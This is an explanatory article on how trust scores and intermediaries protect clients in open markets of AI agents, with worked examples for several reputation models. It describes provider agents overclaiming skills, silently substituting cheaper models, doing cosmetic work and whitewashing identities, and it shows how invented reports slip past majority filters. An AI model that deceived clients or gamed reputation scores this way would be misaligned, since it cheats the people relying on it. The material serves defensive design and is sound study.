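# Trusted intermediaries for open multi-agent environments: how they work and how well they resist malicious providers

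## What a trusted intermediary does in an open agent environment

A trusted intermediary is a service, program or protocol that gives software agents a reason to rely on other agents they do not know. A software agent is a program that carries out tasks for an owner with some independence. Most new ones are large language models connected to tools such as a browser or a payment account. Online marketplaces faced the same problem of trust between strangers, in their case people, and addressed it with published ratings and protected payments. Computer scientists have modelled trust between programs since the 1990s, and this work became useful in practice once companies released protocols that let one owner's agent hire another's.

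The problem is hardest in an open multi-agent environment, where agents with different owners enter, leave and deal with one another, and no central party decides who may take part. Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings (2004), in *Trust in multi-agent systems*, pointed out that each agent there probably serves its own owner's interest, and that an agent that has cheated can leave and rejoin under a new identity. Such environments now exist outside the laboratory. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, cite OpenClaw, an open-source framework released in January 2026, whose agents deal with services across the web without an existing register of acceptable counterparties. They think the identity registries and reputation systems that might support such dealings are largely immature.

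### A client and three strangers

Suppose a retailer's agent has a table of 200,000 customer records, full of duplicates and misspelt towns, and needs it clean by morning. It searches a registry, a shared list of agents or tools, and finds three data-cleaning agents that advertise the same skill and each ask for $40 in advance. A clean table is worth $100 to the retailer, and a botched one nothing. The retailer's agent is the client, the three data-cleaning agents are providers, and any other agent that reports its experience with them is a witness.

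Provider A spends $30 on computing for each job and returns a usable table nine times in ten. Provider B runs a small, cheap model that merges the records of different customers who share a name, and its tables are usable one time in five. Provider C has the same equipment as A, but it can also choose to reformat only the dates and still collect the $40. The client sees three identical advertisements and has no way to estimate p, the chance of a usable table. Hiring brings the client 100p − 40 dollars on average, so it should hire only when p exceeds 0.4.

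The buyer may still struggle to judge the quality of the work after delivery, since finding the wrong merges among 200,000 rows can cost as much as the cleaning did. Economists call this kind of service a credence good.

### Hidden quality and hidden action

Provider B was bad before the client arrived. Economists call this hidden quality, or hidden information, and it leads to adverse selection. George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars, gave the standard analysis. Buyers who cannot tell good from bad offer an average price, good sellers leave because that price is too low for them, and the average falls. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies the argument to networks of agents. Here, if one provider in ten resembles A and nine resemble B, a client choosing blindly gets a usable table 27% of the time and should pay at most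 $27. Careful work costs $30, so A withdraws, and the share of usable tables drops to 20%. This can happen without anyone lying because, as Mittal notes, a language model can produce a completely confident but wrong description of its own competence.

Provider C could do the work but chooses not to. This is hidden action, or moral hazard, and unlike B's incompetence, it responds to incentives. Assume that careful work always satisfies the client. C earns $10 from careful work and $40 from the cosmetic edit, so it will cheat if it expects no more jobs. Let δ be the value today of a dollar from the next job, allowing for the chance that no next job comes. Steady honest work is worth 10/(1 − δ) to C. Cheating once and never working again is worth 40, so honesty pays when δ is at least 0.75. That threshold assumes that clients detect every botched table. If they detect only a fraction q, it rises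 to 30/(30 + 10q), which is about 0.86 when they catch half and 0.97 when they catch one in ten.

Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008), in *Seller Reputation*, illustrate the difference with a chef, who may lack talent (hidden quality) or may buy cheap ingredients (hidden action). Buyers learn about talent, a fixed trait, from past meals, but a reputation for good ingredients is a belief about what the chef will find worth doing. The two problems therefore need different remedies, since a test before hiring exposes B, but C passes it and then cheats on the paid job.

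Both problems appear in the market for access to language models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 24 endpoints run by "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares an endpoint's answers with those typical of the advertised model, and another three differed greatly from the official version. The "GPT-5" sold by two services resembled GLM-4 or DeepSeek-V3, models from other companies. A provider can also cheat on only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) calls this partial substitution and identifies a low rate of it as the hard case for an auditor, because the provider saves money while most answers remain genuine. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) starts from the problem that users who notice a bad answer cannot tell bad luck from deliberate degradation.

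### Trusted and trustworthy

Clients trust a provider when they are willing to rely on it. A provider is trustworthy when it is able and disposed to do the job. In *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, Hu and Rong (2025) adopt the philosopher Onora O'Neill's aim of trusting the trustworthy but not the untrustworthy. An intermediary can therefore fail by steering the client towards an untrustworthy provider or away from a trustworthy one.

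Singh, in *Trustworthy Service Composition*, observed that a party may hold valid security credentials and act within its permissions without acting in the client's interest. How much evidence a client needs also depends on the job. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats reputation as a public history and trust as a private threshold that each client sets, so a record good enough for work on a customer table may not be enough for work on the payroll. Reid and colleagues argue that without shared governance a counterparty's trustworthiness may be unknowable, because an adversary can manipulate the behaviour from which others infer it. They advise treating every stranger as a possible adversary.

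The intermediary needs the same scrutiny. Singh warned that clients may have no basis for trusting a directory. The word "trusted" in "trusted intermediary" describes the intermediary's role and doesn't establish that it deserves trust.

### The four jobs

An intermediary can help the retailer's agent in four ways, and a given one may do only some of them.

A trusted intermediary can give each agent a permanent identity, so that its past behavior stays attached to it. Ordinary authentication isn't enough for this. *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models* (Such) gives the example of a buyer that is certain it is dealing with "seller1" but doesn't know that "seller1" and "seller2" are the same agent.

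A trusted intermediary can record and score providers' conduct by collecting reports from witnesses and combining them into a trust score, a number that estimates how well a provider will perform for a given client. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) says that reputation both informs clients about providers' ability and disciplines providers' behaviour. The record is therefore relevant to both B and C.

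A third party can hold payment until the work is checked. The client might plant 200 rows whose correct form it already knows, while the third party keeps the $40 in escrow until those rows are returned correctly. If the check catches a botched table with probability q, cheating earns C an average of 40(1 − q) dollars, which is less than the $10 from honest work once q passes 0.75. C then has reason to be honest even if it expects no more jobs. If the check is weaker, a deposit that C forfeits when caught can reduce what it earns by cheating. At q = 0.5, a $20 deposit lowers the average to $10, the same as honest work.

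Finally, the intermediary can exclude a provider by removing it from the registry, or punish it by taking its deposit. Exclusion depends on the intermediary's other jobs, because it achieves nothing against a provider that can register again under another name, and it harms honest providers if the reports behind it are false.

Ramchurn and colleagues distinguish individual-level trust, which is an agent's beliefs about its partner, from system-level trust, where the rules of the encounter make honest conduct the best choice. Scores support individual-level trust, and escrow supports system-level trust. They regard the two as complementary because rules that secure honesty sometimes reduce efficiency.

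### Six grounds for relying on a stranger

Hu and Rong sort the grounds that agent protocols offer into six. The table sets them against the four jobs.

| Basis | What the client relies on | Job it serves | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The provider's description of itself | None alone; it gives the client something to check | The provider can overstate |
| Brief | A signed credential, usually from an outside issuer | Fixing identity, vouching for skills | Careless or captured issuers, slow revocation |
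| Reputation | Reports of past dealings | Recording and scoring | False reports, new identities, delay |
| Proof | Cryptographic or hardware evidence of what a program did | Checking work | Cost; tasks that nobody can specify exactly |
| Stake | A deposit the provider can lose | Punishing | Unreliable fault-finding, gains larger than the deposit |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what the provider can reach | Excluding it from data and powers | Escapes from the limits, lost usefulness |

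They conclude that no single mechanism suffices, and the data-cleaning case supports this. A credential might show that B's operator is a registered company. An attestation, a signed statement that a certain fact holds, might show that C ran the advertised program, but the program could still merge the wrong customer records. A sandbox, which cuts a program off from everything it does not need, stops a provider from passing on the customer records but does not improve the quality of the cleaning.

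Hu and Rong recommend matching the safeguards to the possible harm. Claims and credentials are enough for read-only queries. Small reversible payments need signed requests, receipts and modest deposits. Actions with serious consequences need proofs or several independent validators, plus a deposit or insurance large enough to cover the worst possible loss. Reputation may help rank candidates for these actions, but it should not replace the proofs. Hu and Rong base these recommendations on a comparison of designs and earlier literature. The comparison is good evidence that each safeguard leaves a gap, but weaker evidence that combining safeguards closes it, because two safeguards can share a weakness. Easily created identities, for example, undermine both reputation and deposits.

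### How providers and reviewers cheat

Such's chapter and Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, between them describe most of the known attacks on reputation. Newer work on language-model agents adds a few. Providers cheat in these ways:

- Overclaiming: advertising a skill or a level of reliability that the provider lacks.
- Silent substitution: answering some or all requests with a cheaper model than the advertised one.
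- Whitewashing: dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one.
- Sybil attack: acting through many false identities, whether to sell or to review.
- Discrimination: serving most clients well and a chosen few badly, so that the overall score stays high.
- Value imbalance: earning a good score on small jobs and cheating on a large one.
- Reputation lag: cheating many clients quickly, before the first bad reports take effect.
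- Reputation milking: behaving well until trust is high and defecting when the gain is greatest.
- Job picking: accepting only easy tasks to inflate a success rate.

Reviewers, and groups that include them, have their own methods:

- Ballot stuffing: false praise of an ally.
- Bad-mouthing: false criticism of a rival.
- Orchestrated attack: dividing roles within a group, so that some members cheat while others build up good scores and support them.
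- Corrupt certification: colluding with whoever tests providers or settles disputes.
- Denial of service: disabling the scoring system, so that clients must choose without it.

Discrimination and job picking make a score misleading even though every witness tells the truth, so a filter for lies will not catch them. For attacks that do use lies, Hoffman and colleagues describe a trade-off. A score that reacts strongly to complaints punishes cheats quickly but also makes bad-mouthing more effective, while one that reacts slowly protects victims of slander but lets cheats carry on. None of the systems they surveyed defended against every class of attack, and they considered a perfect defence against orchestrated attacks an open problem.

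Defences can be compared by attack cost, the least an attacker must spend to move a score or rank to a chosen level. If new identities are free and newcomers can find work at once, a provider can shed a bad reputation at no cost by rejoining under a new identity (whitewashing), and the incentive to stay honest disappears.

### What A2A and MCP supply

Much of the current discussion concerns two protocols, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). MCP connects agents to tools, each of which comes with a name, a description and a specification of its inputs and outputs. A2A lets agents find each other through "agent cards" that list their skills, then exchange messages and follow a task to completion. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) describes MCP as dealing with what an agent can do and A2A as dealing with which agent handles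 a task.

With these, the retailer's agent can find A, B and C, send any of them the table and receive a result in the right format, but it cannot learn how often the result is correct. Mittal compared MCP tools and A2A agent cards and found that neither has a field for reliability, for the evidence behind a claim or for the date when that evidence expires. The omission matters more when providers hire other providers. If three agents in a chain are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the final answer is correct only about 61% of the time.

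In Hu and Rong's terms, A2A relies mainly on claim and constraint, and uses some credentials to secure the connection. It prescribes no shared reputation, deposits or proof of correct work. That suits a company whose agents deal with known partners behind access controls, but a client dealing with strangers is left to rely on what agents say about themselves. Web certificates do not help much because they authenticate domains, not conduct, as *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) notes. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a proposed standard for public registries of agents, is one attempt to address this problem.

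### Four kinds of evidence

Theorems give the firmest conclusions, within their assumptions. Mittal argues formally that honest and overclaiming providers will separate when the cost c of sustaining a false claim exceeds the gain g from making it. This gives designers a target, but it does not establish how large c or g is in any actual market. It also assumes that providers respond to profit, which a badly calibrated language model may not do.

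Simulations can handle messier situations, with hundreds of agents, mixed strategies and scores that change over time. Their weakness is the choice of attackers. When designers test their own system, a good result shows only that its scores withstand the attacks they thought of. Jøsang (2010) complained in *Robustness of Trust and Reputation Systems* that most robustness tests were of this kind and used simple simulated scenarios.

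Measurements of live systems, such as the fingerprint tests on shadow APIs, record what real participants did with real money at stake. They miss undetected cheating and can seldom establish what would have happened under different rules. There are also few suitable systems to measure. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026), a survey, found that most work in its area still consists of local protocols, proposed architectures and single prototypes.

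Experiments test whether the language-model agents that would use an intermediary behave as the theory expects. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) placed GPT-5.1 agents in simulated markets for credence goods that lasted either one round or sixteen. The one-round markets mostly broke down, except where the rules made sellers liable or the experimenters had given sellers a preference for efficient outcomes. Reputation and verifiability had ambiguous effects, and Erlei and Meub conclude that agent markets need different institutions from those that work for people. Such an experiment can vary one rule at a time, which live markets rarely allow. But its results are specific to the model and instructions used, and a newer model may behave differently.

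## How a trust score is computed from experience and reports

A trust score starts from a record of past jobs. If the retailer's agent has hired a provider ten times and received eight usable tables, the simplest estimate of p, the chance that the next table is usable, is 8/10. This estimate gives a perfect score to a provider that succeeded at its only job, and no score to a provider without a record. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed a formula that avoids both problems.

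### Counting good and bad outcomes

The client does not know p, so the beta model spreads its belief over every value from 0 to 1. The curve that describes this spread is a beta distribution. Before the first job it is flat, which means that every value of p is equally plausible. After r good and s bad outcomes, its height at p is proportional to p^r × (1 − p)^s, and its mean, the expected success rate, is

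(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The effect is the same as starting every record with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Eight good jobs and two bad ones give 9/12, or 0.75. Eighty good and twenty bad give 81/102, or about 0.79. The estimate is similar, but the curve is much narrower, with a standard deviation of 0.04 instead of 0.12. This matters when the stakes are high, for example if the retailer will hand over its payroll only to a provider with p of at least 0.7. The chance that the provider falls short of that is 31% with the ten-job record and less than 2% with the hundred-job record.

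Clients can also pool their experience. In Jøsang and Ismail's design, a central service adds up the good and bad outcomes that all clients report and publishes the result. A half-satisfactory job can count as 0.5 good and 0.5 bad, and the service can give expensive jobs more weight than trivial ones. The addition is valid only if the reports are independent, so the service must not count the same experience twice. The design also assumes that no provider can change its identity.

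Providers that behave differently can have the same score. *Dirichlet Reputation Systems* (Jøsang and Haller, 2007) gives the example of one service that receives ten average ratings and another that receives five of the lowest grade and five of the highest. Both score 0.5. For the retailer, the second pattern might indicate a provider like C, which does careful work on some jobs and a cosmetic edit on others. The paper extends the model to several grades and keeps a separate count for each, so a client can see how the ratings are distributed.

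### Forgetting old evidence

Providers change, for example when an owner replaces the model behind an agent. Jøsang and Ismail therefore multiply the existing totals by a forgetting factor λ, between 0 and 1, before adding each new report. Earlier reports keep their full weight if λ is 1 and are ignored if λ is 0.

If a provider does 25 good jobs and then only bad ones, its estimate takes 38 bad jobs to fall to 0.4, the retailer's break-even point, when there is no forgetting. With a forgetting factor of λ = 0.9, nine bad jobs are enough.

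Forgetting also limits how much evidence a score can reflect. At λ = 0.9, the totals never exceed the equivalent of ten recent jobs, however long the record. Even unbroken success cannot raise the estimate above 11/12, or about 0.92, and the score never becomes as certain as one based on a hundred equally weighted jobs. The best λ depends on how quickly providers change, which a client seldom knows.

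### FIRE's four sources

The beta model needs outcomes to count, and in an open environment a client often has few of its own. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, in *FIRE*, responded in 2004 with a model that combines four sources of information. Huynh (2006), in *Trust and Reputation in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, revised its formulas and tested it more widely. In the revised version, a client rates each job from −1 (worst) to +1 (best), separately for aspects such as quality and honesty, and keeps its ten latest ratings of each provider. It then draws on the following:

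- Interaction trust comes from the client's own ratings.
- Role-based trust comes from rules that the client's owner writes. One of Huynh's examples gives any ordinary seller −0.2 for quality, with a strength of only 0.3. Another expects complete honesty from an agent with the same owner, at full strength.
- Witness reputation comes from other clients. The client asks two acquaintances for their ratings of the provider. An acquaintance that has none refers it to two more agents, and the search stops after a chain of five referrals.
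- Certified reputation comes from references that past clients have signed. The provider stores them and presents them on request, as a job applicant would.

Certified reputation was the new element. The client doesn't have to search for references, and because past clients sign them, the provider can't alter what they wrote. However, the provider chooses which references to show, and a sensible provider will show only the best. Huynh therefore expects these references to overstate the provider's quality and gives them the least weight.

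### From ratings to one score

Recent ratings count for more. At the default setting, the weight of a rating halves every five rounds of the simulation, so a rating that is t rounds old has weight ω = 0.5^(t/5). The trust value T from one source is the weighted mean of its ratings v:

T = Σ(ω × v) / Σω

For role-based trust, the strength of each rule replaces ω.

FIRE then works out how far to rely on each T. At the default settings, the reliability of a source is

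ρ = (1 − 0.5^Σω) × (1 − D/2)

where D is the weighted average distance between the ratings and T. The left-hand bracket grows with the amount of recent evidence: one brand-new rating makes it 0.5, two make it 0.75 and three make it 0.875. The right-hand bracket shrinks when the ratings disagree, because an erratic provider is harder to predict.

The final score is a weighted mean of the four values of T. Each source's weight is its reliability ρ multiplied by a coefficient W that the owner sets. Huynh used 1 for the client's own experience, 1 for roles, 0.5 for witnesses and 0.25 for references.

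Suppose the retailer's agent has used provider C twice. It rated this round's job +0.2 and a job five rounds ago +0.8. Two witnesses report ratings of +0.5 and −0.1, both five rounds old. C presents four references, also five rounds old, each with a perfect rating of +1. No role-based rule applies.

| Source | Trust value T | Reliability ρ | Coefficient W | Final weight W × ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
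| Own experience | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Witnesses | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| References | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

For the client's own experience, the two ratings have weights of 1 and 0.5, so T is (0.2 + 0.4)/1.5 = 0.4. The amount of evidence gives 1 − 0.5^1.5, or 0.65, and the disagreement between the ratings lowers this to 0.56. The final score is 0.47. It would have been about 0.35 without the references, so the praise C selected raised it noticeably despite its low coefficient.

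The effect is larger for a client with no experience of C and no witnesses, for whom C would score a perfect 1.0. FIRE also calculates a reliability for the overall score by dividing the sum of the final weights by the sum of the coefficients. Here the reliability would be only 0.07, which is a useful warning, but the clients in Huynh's simulations ranked known providers by score alone.

Double counting is also a risk. Huynh argues that FIRE avoids it because every rating is first-hand, but the formulas don't prevent one job from counting as both a reference and a witness report. This may happen when a satisfied client gives a provider a reference and later sends the same rating to another client as a witness.

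### What the simulations found

Huynh tested FIRE in a simulated market for a single service, with 100 providers: 10 good, 40 ordinary, 45 bad and 5 intermittent. Each job gave the client between −10 and +10 units of utility. Good providers averaged between 5 and 10, ordinary ones between 0 and 5, and bad ones between −10 and 0, with some random variation from job to job. Intermittent providers delivered random utility between −5 and +5. Clients and providers had positions on a sphere, and quality fell when a client was too far from its provider.

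Groups of 500 clients chose providers over 500 rounds. One group used FIRE, another chose at random, and a third used SPORAS, an earlier model in which a central service keeps one public score for each provider. SPORAS adjusts that score after every report. The adjustment is larger when the reporter has a high reputation and smaller when the provider already has a very high score.

Choosing providers at random lost about one unit per job. Measured from that baseline, FIRE gained about 40% more than SPORAS, even though after ten rounds a FIRE client based each evaluation on only 3.3 ratings on average, compared with 15.6 for SPORAS. Huynh attributes FIRE's advantage to the weight it gave the client's own experience, whereas SPORAS pooled the experiences of near and distant clients, who received different quality. FIRE's approach helps when quality varies between clients, as the simulation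 was designed to make it do, but the margin might be smaller in a market where a provider serves everyone equally well.

Huynh measured each source's contribution by comparing versions of FIRE with and without it. Adding either witnesses or references gave better results than the client's own experience alone. References helped much sooner, as the average utility in the first ten jobs shows. The upper two rows come from the comparison with SPORAS and the lower two from a separate experiment.

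| What clients used | Job 1 | Job 5 | Job 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPORAS | 0.20 | 3.53 | 3.62 |
| FIRE | −0.16 | 5.06 | 5.53 |
| Own experience and witnesses | −0.50 | 0.40 | 2.57 |
| Own experience, witnesses and references | 0.71 | 5.02 | 5.89 |

Clients that relied only on their own experience needed more than 100 jobs to do reasonably well, and still did worse than clients with references did after five. The simulation also ran about 15 times faster with references than with witnesses, because clients did not have to search. Huynh did not test role-based trust, since its rules depend on the application. The first-job figures are somewhat uncertain, because FIRE's own average differed by 0.87 between the two experiments.

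The benefit was shorter-lived in the 2004 simulations, where only 10 of the 100 providers were bad, 55 were ordinary, 25 intermittent and 10 good. Huynh and colleagues found that witnesses helped for about the first 40 jobs, after which clients without them caught up. Adding references raised utility by 1.5 units on the first job, but that lead disappeared after 44 jobs, and clients with references occasionally fell slightly behind because the references overstated providers' quality. Reports may help more when bad providers are common, but the formulas and coefficients also changed between the two versions, so this comparison cannot show why the benefit differed.

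Huynh then let the population change. In separate experiments, up to 2% of providers or 5% of clients were new each round, agents moved around the sphere, or providers drifted in quality. Clients using FIRE still earned about 6 units per job when providers came and went, moved or drifted. They earned about 4 when providers had a small probability each round of switching type outright, such as from good to bad (the thesis gives both 2% and 5%). With all these changes at once, clients using FIRE earned between 4 and 5, while those using SPORAS did little better than clients choosing at random. Old ratings lose weight quickly in FIRE, which probably explains much of the difference.

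These results are two decades old and come from scripted agents whose quality followed a simple statistical pattern. It is unclear whether anyone has repeated them with language-model agents. The experiment in which providers change type is probably the most relevant to current markets, because such a change resembles the silent replacement of one model by another. But each simulated provider offered a single service with one average quality, whereas a language model may be reliable on one kind of table and hopeless on another.

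### The assumption of honest reports

All of these results depend on Huynh's stated assumptions that agents are willing to share their ratings and that they report them truthfully. Huynh and colleagues also assumed truthful reporting in 2004 and acknowledged that this assumption does not suit an open system.

The only distortion in the simulations is that providers choose their best references. The assumptions exclude ballot stuffing, bad-mouthing, references that a provider arranges with its friends, and witnesses that refuse to answer, perhaps to avoid helping a competitor. A provider also sees the references its clients write, so it may retaliate against critics or treat them better next time in the hope of a kinder reference. Huynh left that problem to future work, but later chapters of the thesis drop the assumption of honesty and add a filter for inaccurate reports.

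The simulations therefore show how much truthful information helps a client and how quickly each source provides it. They do not show that FIRE's basic formula can withstand an attack. Certified reputation, the source that helped new clients most, is especially vulnerable because the provider controls it.

### ReGreT and TRAVOS

ReGreT, which Jordi Sabater and Carles Sierra introduced in 2001, draws on more social information than FIRE. It combines a client's own experience with witness reports, the reputation of agents associated with the provider, and default values based on the provider's role. It also uses the relationship between a witness and the provider to estimate how credible the witness is. *Computational trust and reputation models for open multi-agent systems* (Pinyol and Sabater-Mir, 2011) therefore lists ReGreT among the models that account for cheating by witnesses and FIRE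 among those that do not. Its description of FIRE fits the basic version.

To get the extra information, ReGreT needs a map of who works with whom. Huynh objects that ReGreT does not specify how an agent could build one. The simulated market had no such map, so ReGreT would have had only the client's own experience to use.

FIRE took that part of its design from ReGreT, but it bases each rating's weight only on the rating's age. ReGreT weights each rating in proportion to the time at which the client recorded it. Ratings from times 1 and 2 therefore receive one third and two thirds of the weight, while ratings from times 100 and 101 count almost equally, even though both pairs are one time step apart.

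*TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) uses less information than either. It records each job as a success or a failure and applies the beta formula to the client's own record. It then calculates the client's confidence, which is the probability that the true success rate lies within a chosen margin of the estimate. With a margin of 0.1, a record of 8 good jobs and 2 bad ones gives a confidence of about 58%, and 80 good and 20 bad gives about 99%.

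If the client's confidence is below a chosen minimum, it asks witnesses for their counts and adds them to its own. With a minimum of 95%, a client with the ten-job record would ask witnesses, but one with the hundred-job record would not. This rule avoids unnecessary requests and keeps misleading reports away from clients that already know enough. FIRE, by contrast, combines all the sources the client has chosen to use, regardless of how much experience the client has. TRAVOS's simplicity means it cannot distinguish a slightly flawed table from a useless one, and Huynh considers it too limited for open systems.

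Teacy and colleagues give three conditions under which adding up the counts is as good as having seen every job oneself: witnesses report truthfully, the provider behaves the same way towards every client, and clients agree on what counts as a success. Discrimination between clients breaks the second condition, as distance did in Huynh's simulations. TRAVOS also compares each witness's past reports with what the client later experienced, and discounts witnesses that have been inaccurate.

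### Scoring a newcomer

FIRE's certified reputation works well for a new client, which can read the references of established providers, but a new provider has no references, witnesses or history with anyone.

The basic beta formula gives such a provider a score of 1/2. This is above the retailer's break-even point of 0.4, so the retailer would hire any newcomer. But in the earlier market, where a blind choice yields a usable table 27% of the time, hiring a stranger for $40 loses $13 on average.

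Jøsang and Haller replace the neutral starting point with a base rate, which can follow the average score of the whole community. For simple good and bad outcomes and a base rate a, the estimate becomes

(r + 2a) / (r + s + 2)

With a = 0.27, a newcomer scores 0.27 and the retailer turns it away. One success would raise the newcomer's score to 0.51, but it can't succeed until someone gives it a job. To get that job, a newcomer like A could charge slightly less than $27 for its first table and lose a little over $3, in the hope that a good record would make up the loss. A system can also replace the 2 in both places with a larger number, which gives the base rate more weight and the first few jobs less.

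The starting score also affects whitewashing. Under the basic formula, a provider with two good jobs and eight bad ones scores 0.25, and it can return to 0.5 by registering under a new name. SPORAS prevents this gain by starting everyone at the lowest possible score. The drawback is that an honest newcomer starts with the same score as the worst provider.

FIRE may produce no score for a new provider. Huynh suggests that the provider join a scheme that vouches for its members' quality, as a car dealer may become an authorised dealer for a manufacturer. Clients could then recognise the membership through their role-based rules. The scheme would still have to judge the newcomer by some other means.

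In the simulations, clients also sometimes tried unknown providers. Each client estimated an unknown provider's utility as the average it had observed among providers so far, and compared this with the expected utility of its best-rated provider. It then chose between the two at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(u/T), where u is an option's expected utility and T is a parameter called the temperature. Lower temperatures favor the better option more strongly. If the best known provider offers 6 units and the average is 0, a client tries an unknown provider on 23% of its jobs when T is 5, but on only about one job in 400 when T is 1. Since T falls as clients learn, a provider that joins late has to rely mainly on new clients.

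## False reports about providers and the filters against them

A provider with eight good jobs and two bad ones scores 9/12, or 0.75, under the beta formula. If an ally then submits twenty invented good reports, a tactic called ballot stuffing, the score rises to 29/32, about 0.91. Bad-mouthing by a rival, with twenty invented bad reports, would instead lower the score from 0.75 to 9/32, about 0.28.

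An attacker may need far fewer false reports. Four invented good reports would raise the score of a provider with two good jobs and eight bad ones from 0.25 to 0.44, above the retailer's break-even point of 0.4. Eleven invented bad reports would push the better provider's score below 0.4.

When witnesses report total successes and failures, a single liar can distort the combined score. Teacy and colleagues give an example in which about 800 recorded jobs give a provider a score of 0.66. If a witness then claims about 10,000 jobs, half of them successes and half failures, the combined score falls to 0.51.

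### Asking enough witnesses

If most witnesses are honest, a client can ask several and follow the majority. Sen and Sajja (2002), in *Robustness of Reputation-based Trust*, worked out how many it should ask. They assume N possible witnesses, of whom a known number l always report the opposite of what they believe. The client picks q of them at random, and the chance that more than half of those are honest is

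Σ C(N − l, i) × C(l, q − i) / C(N, q), summed over every whole number i from just above q/2 up to q

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and i is the number of honest witnesses in the sample. The client asks q witnesses, where q is the smallest number that raises this chance to the client's target.

If 10 of 40 witnesses are liars and the client wants a 95% chance that a majority of those it asks are honest, it has to ask nine, which gives 97.1%. Asking seven gives 94.8%, and asking eight gives only 91.1% because a four-four tie is not an honest majority. The number needed grows quickly with the number of liars. With 16 liars among the 40, the client has to ask 25.

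Sen and Sajja simulated 40 clients that used this rule to choose between high and low performers. With a 95% target, average performance held steady until there were about 16 liars and then declined. They attribute the decline to the required number of witnesses exceeding the population, but their formula requires only 25 witnesses at that point, so the decline probably has another cause. Performance also fell when clients underestimated the number of liars, a likely mistake in an open environment. The formula also guarantees only an honest majority, and honest witnesses can still be wrong about a provider, particularly if they have seen little of its work.

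### Dropping reports far from the majority

A majority filter does not require the number of lying witnesses as an input. Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska added one to the beta model in 2004, and Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen describe it in *A Detailed Comparison of Probabilistic Approaches for Coping with Unfair Ratings*. The filter builds a beta distribution from each witness's reports on the provider and computes the provider's score from all the reports together. If the score falls in a tail of a witness's distribution, for example the lowest or highest 1%, the filter discards that witness. It then recomputes the score and repeats the check until no more witnesses are discarded.

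Suppose four honest witnesses each report eight good jobs and two bad ones, and a rival reports twenty bad ones. The combined score is 33/62, or 0.53. The rival's curve has 99% of its weight below 0.20, so the filter discards its reports and the score rises to 0.79. The filter keeps the honest witnesses' reports because 0.53 is low for their curves but not extreme.

The method fails when most of the reports are false. If one honest witness reports eight good jobs and two bad ones, and four rivals each report ten bad ones, the combined score is 0.17 before filtering. The filter discards the honest witness's report, which lowers the score to 0.02. Even a few liars can form a majority. Teacy and colleagues point out that when no honest witness has dealt with a provider, the only agents that offer an opinion are those with a reason to lie. An attacker can also create a majority with false identities.

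An attacker can sometimes get past the filter without controlling a majority of witnesses. Suppose that in the ballot-stuffing example, one honest witness supplies the ten real reports and one ally of the attacker supplies the twenty invented ones. The inflated score of 0.91 is plausible on both witnesses' curves, so a filter with 1% tails removes neither witness.

### Weighting witnesses by their past accuracy

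TRAVOS, by Teacy and colleagues, judges each witness by the client's own experience rather than by majority opinion. It divides the scale from 0 to 1 into five equal bands. When a witness reports on a provider, the client finds the band containing the score implied by the report, then looks up earlier occasions when the same witness gave a report in that band and the client went on to use the provider it described. The successes and failures on those occasions form a new beta curve. The share of the curve's area inside the band is ρ, the estimated probability that the witness is accurate.

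The client then shrinks the report towards ignorance. It moves the report's mean E towards 0.5, the mean of the flat curve that represents no information, and widens its standard deviation σ towards that of the flat curve, 0.289:

new mean = 0.5 + ρ × (E − 0.5)

new standard deviation = 0.289 + ρ × (σ − 0.289)

Finally, the client converts the adjusted curve back into counts of good and bad jobs and adds them to its own counts. The table shows the calculation for a witness that claims twenty good jobs and no bad ones, when the client's own record of the provider is eight good and two bad.

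| What followed this witness's similar reports | ρ | What the twenty claimed successes count as | Provider's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 good jobs, 1 bad | 0.68 | 6.6 good, 0.8 bad | 0.80 |
| No shared history | 0.20 | 0.9 good, 0.3 bad | 0.75 |
| 2 good jobs, 8 bad | Almost 0 | Almost nothing | 0.75 |

Without the adjustment, the score would be 0.91 in every row. The adjustment affects the standard deviation, so it also cuts very large claims the most, and a liar gains little by inventing thousands of jobs.

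Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS with 20 witnesses and 101 simulated providers, whose success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Clients had no experience of the providers they were judging. In populations that contained liars, TRAVOS's average error was never larger than the majority filter's. It also shrank as clients gained experience of each witness, while the filter's error stayed the same. When all 20 witnesses lied, both methods did worse than a client that assumed a success rate of 0.5 for every provider. The majority filter had a small advantage when every witness was honest but imprecise and clients had fewer than ten past dealings with each, because the witnesses' random errors tended to cancel out.

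The main weakness of TRAVOS is that it needs a lot of shared experience between clients and witnesses. When half the witnesses lied and the client had ten past dealings with each, using their reports temporarily made its estimates worse than relying on its own experience alone. The problem disappeared with twenty dealings, but that is a lot to require in a market full of strangers, where clients want reports because they have little experience. Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen found that the majority filter beat TRAVOS when clients had dealt with few providers and most witnesses were honest. TRAVOS also did worse when providers changed their behaviour, because a truthful report about a provider's earlier behaviour can then look false.

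Each unknown witness has little influence, as the middle row of the table shows, but many together can still distort a score. If twenty unknown accounts each claim twenty good jobs for a provider with two good jobs and eight bad ones, TRAVOS raises the provider's score from 0.25 to 0.58.

### Paying witnesses to be honest

A payment scheme tries to change what witnesses report, whereas a filter only processes the reports it receives. If the truth eventually becomes public, as with a weather forecast, a service can pay witnesses for accuracy. But the quality of a cleaned customer table may never become public, so the service can only compare witnesses' reports with each other.

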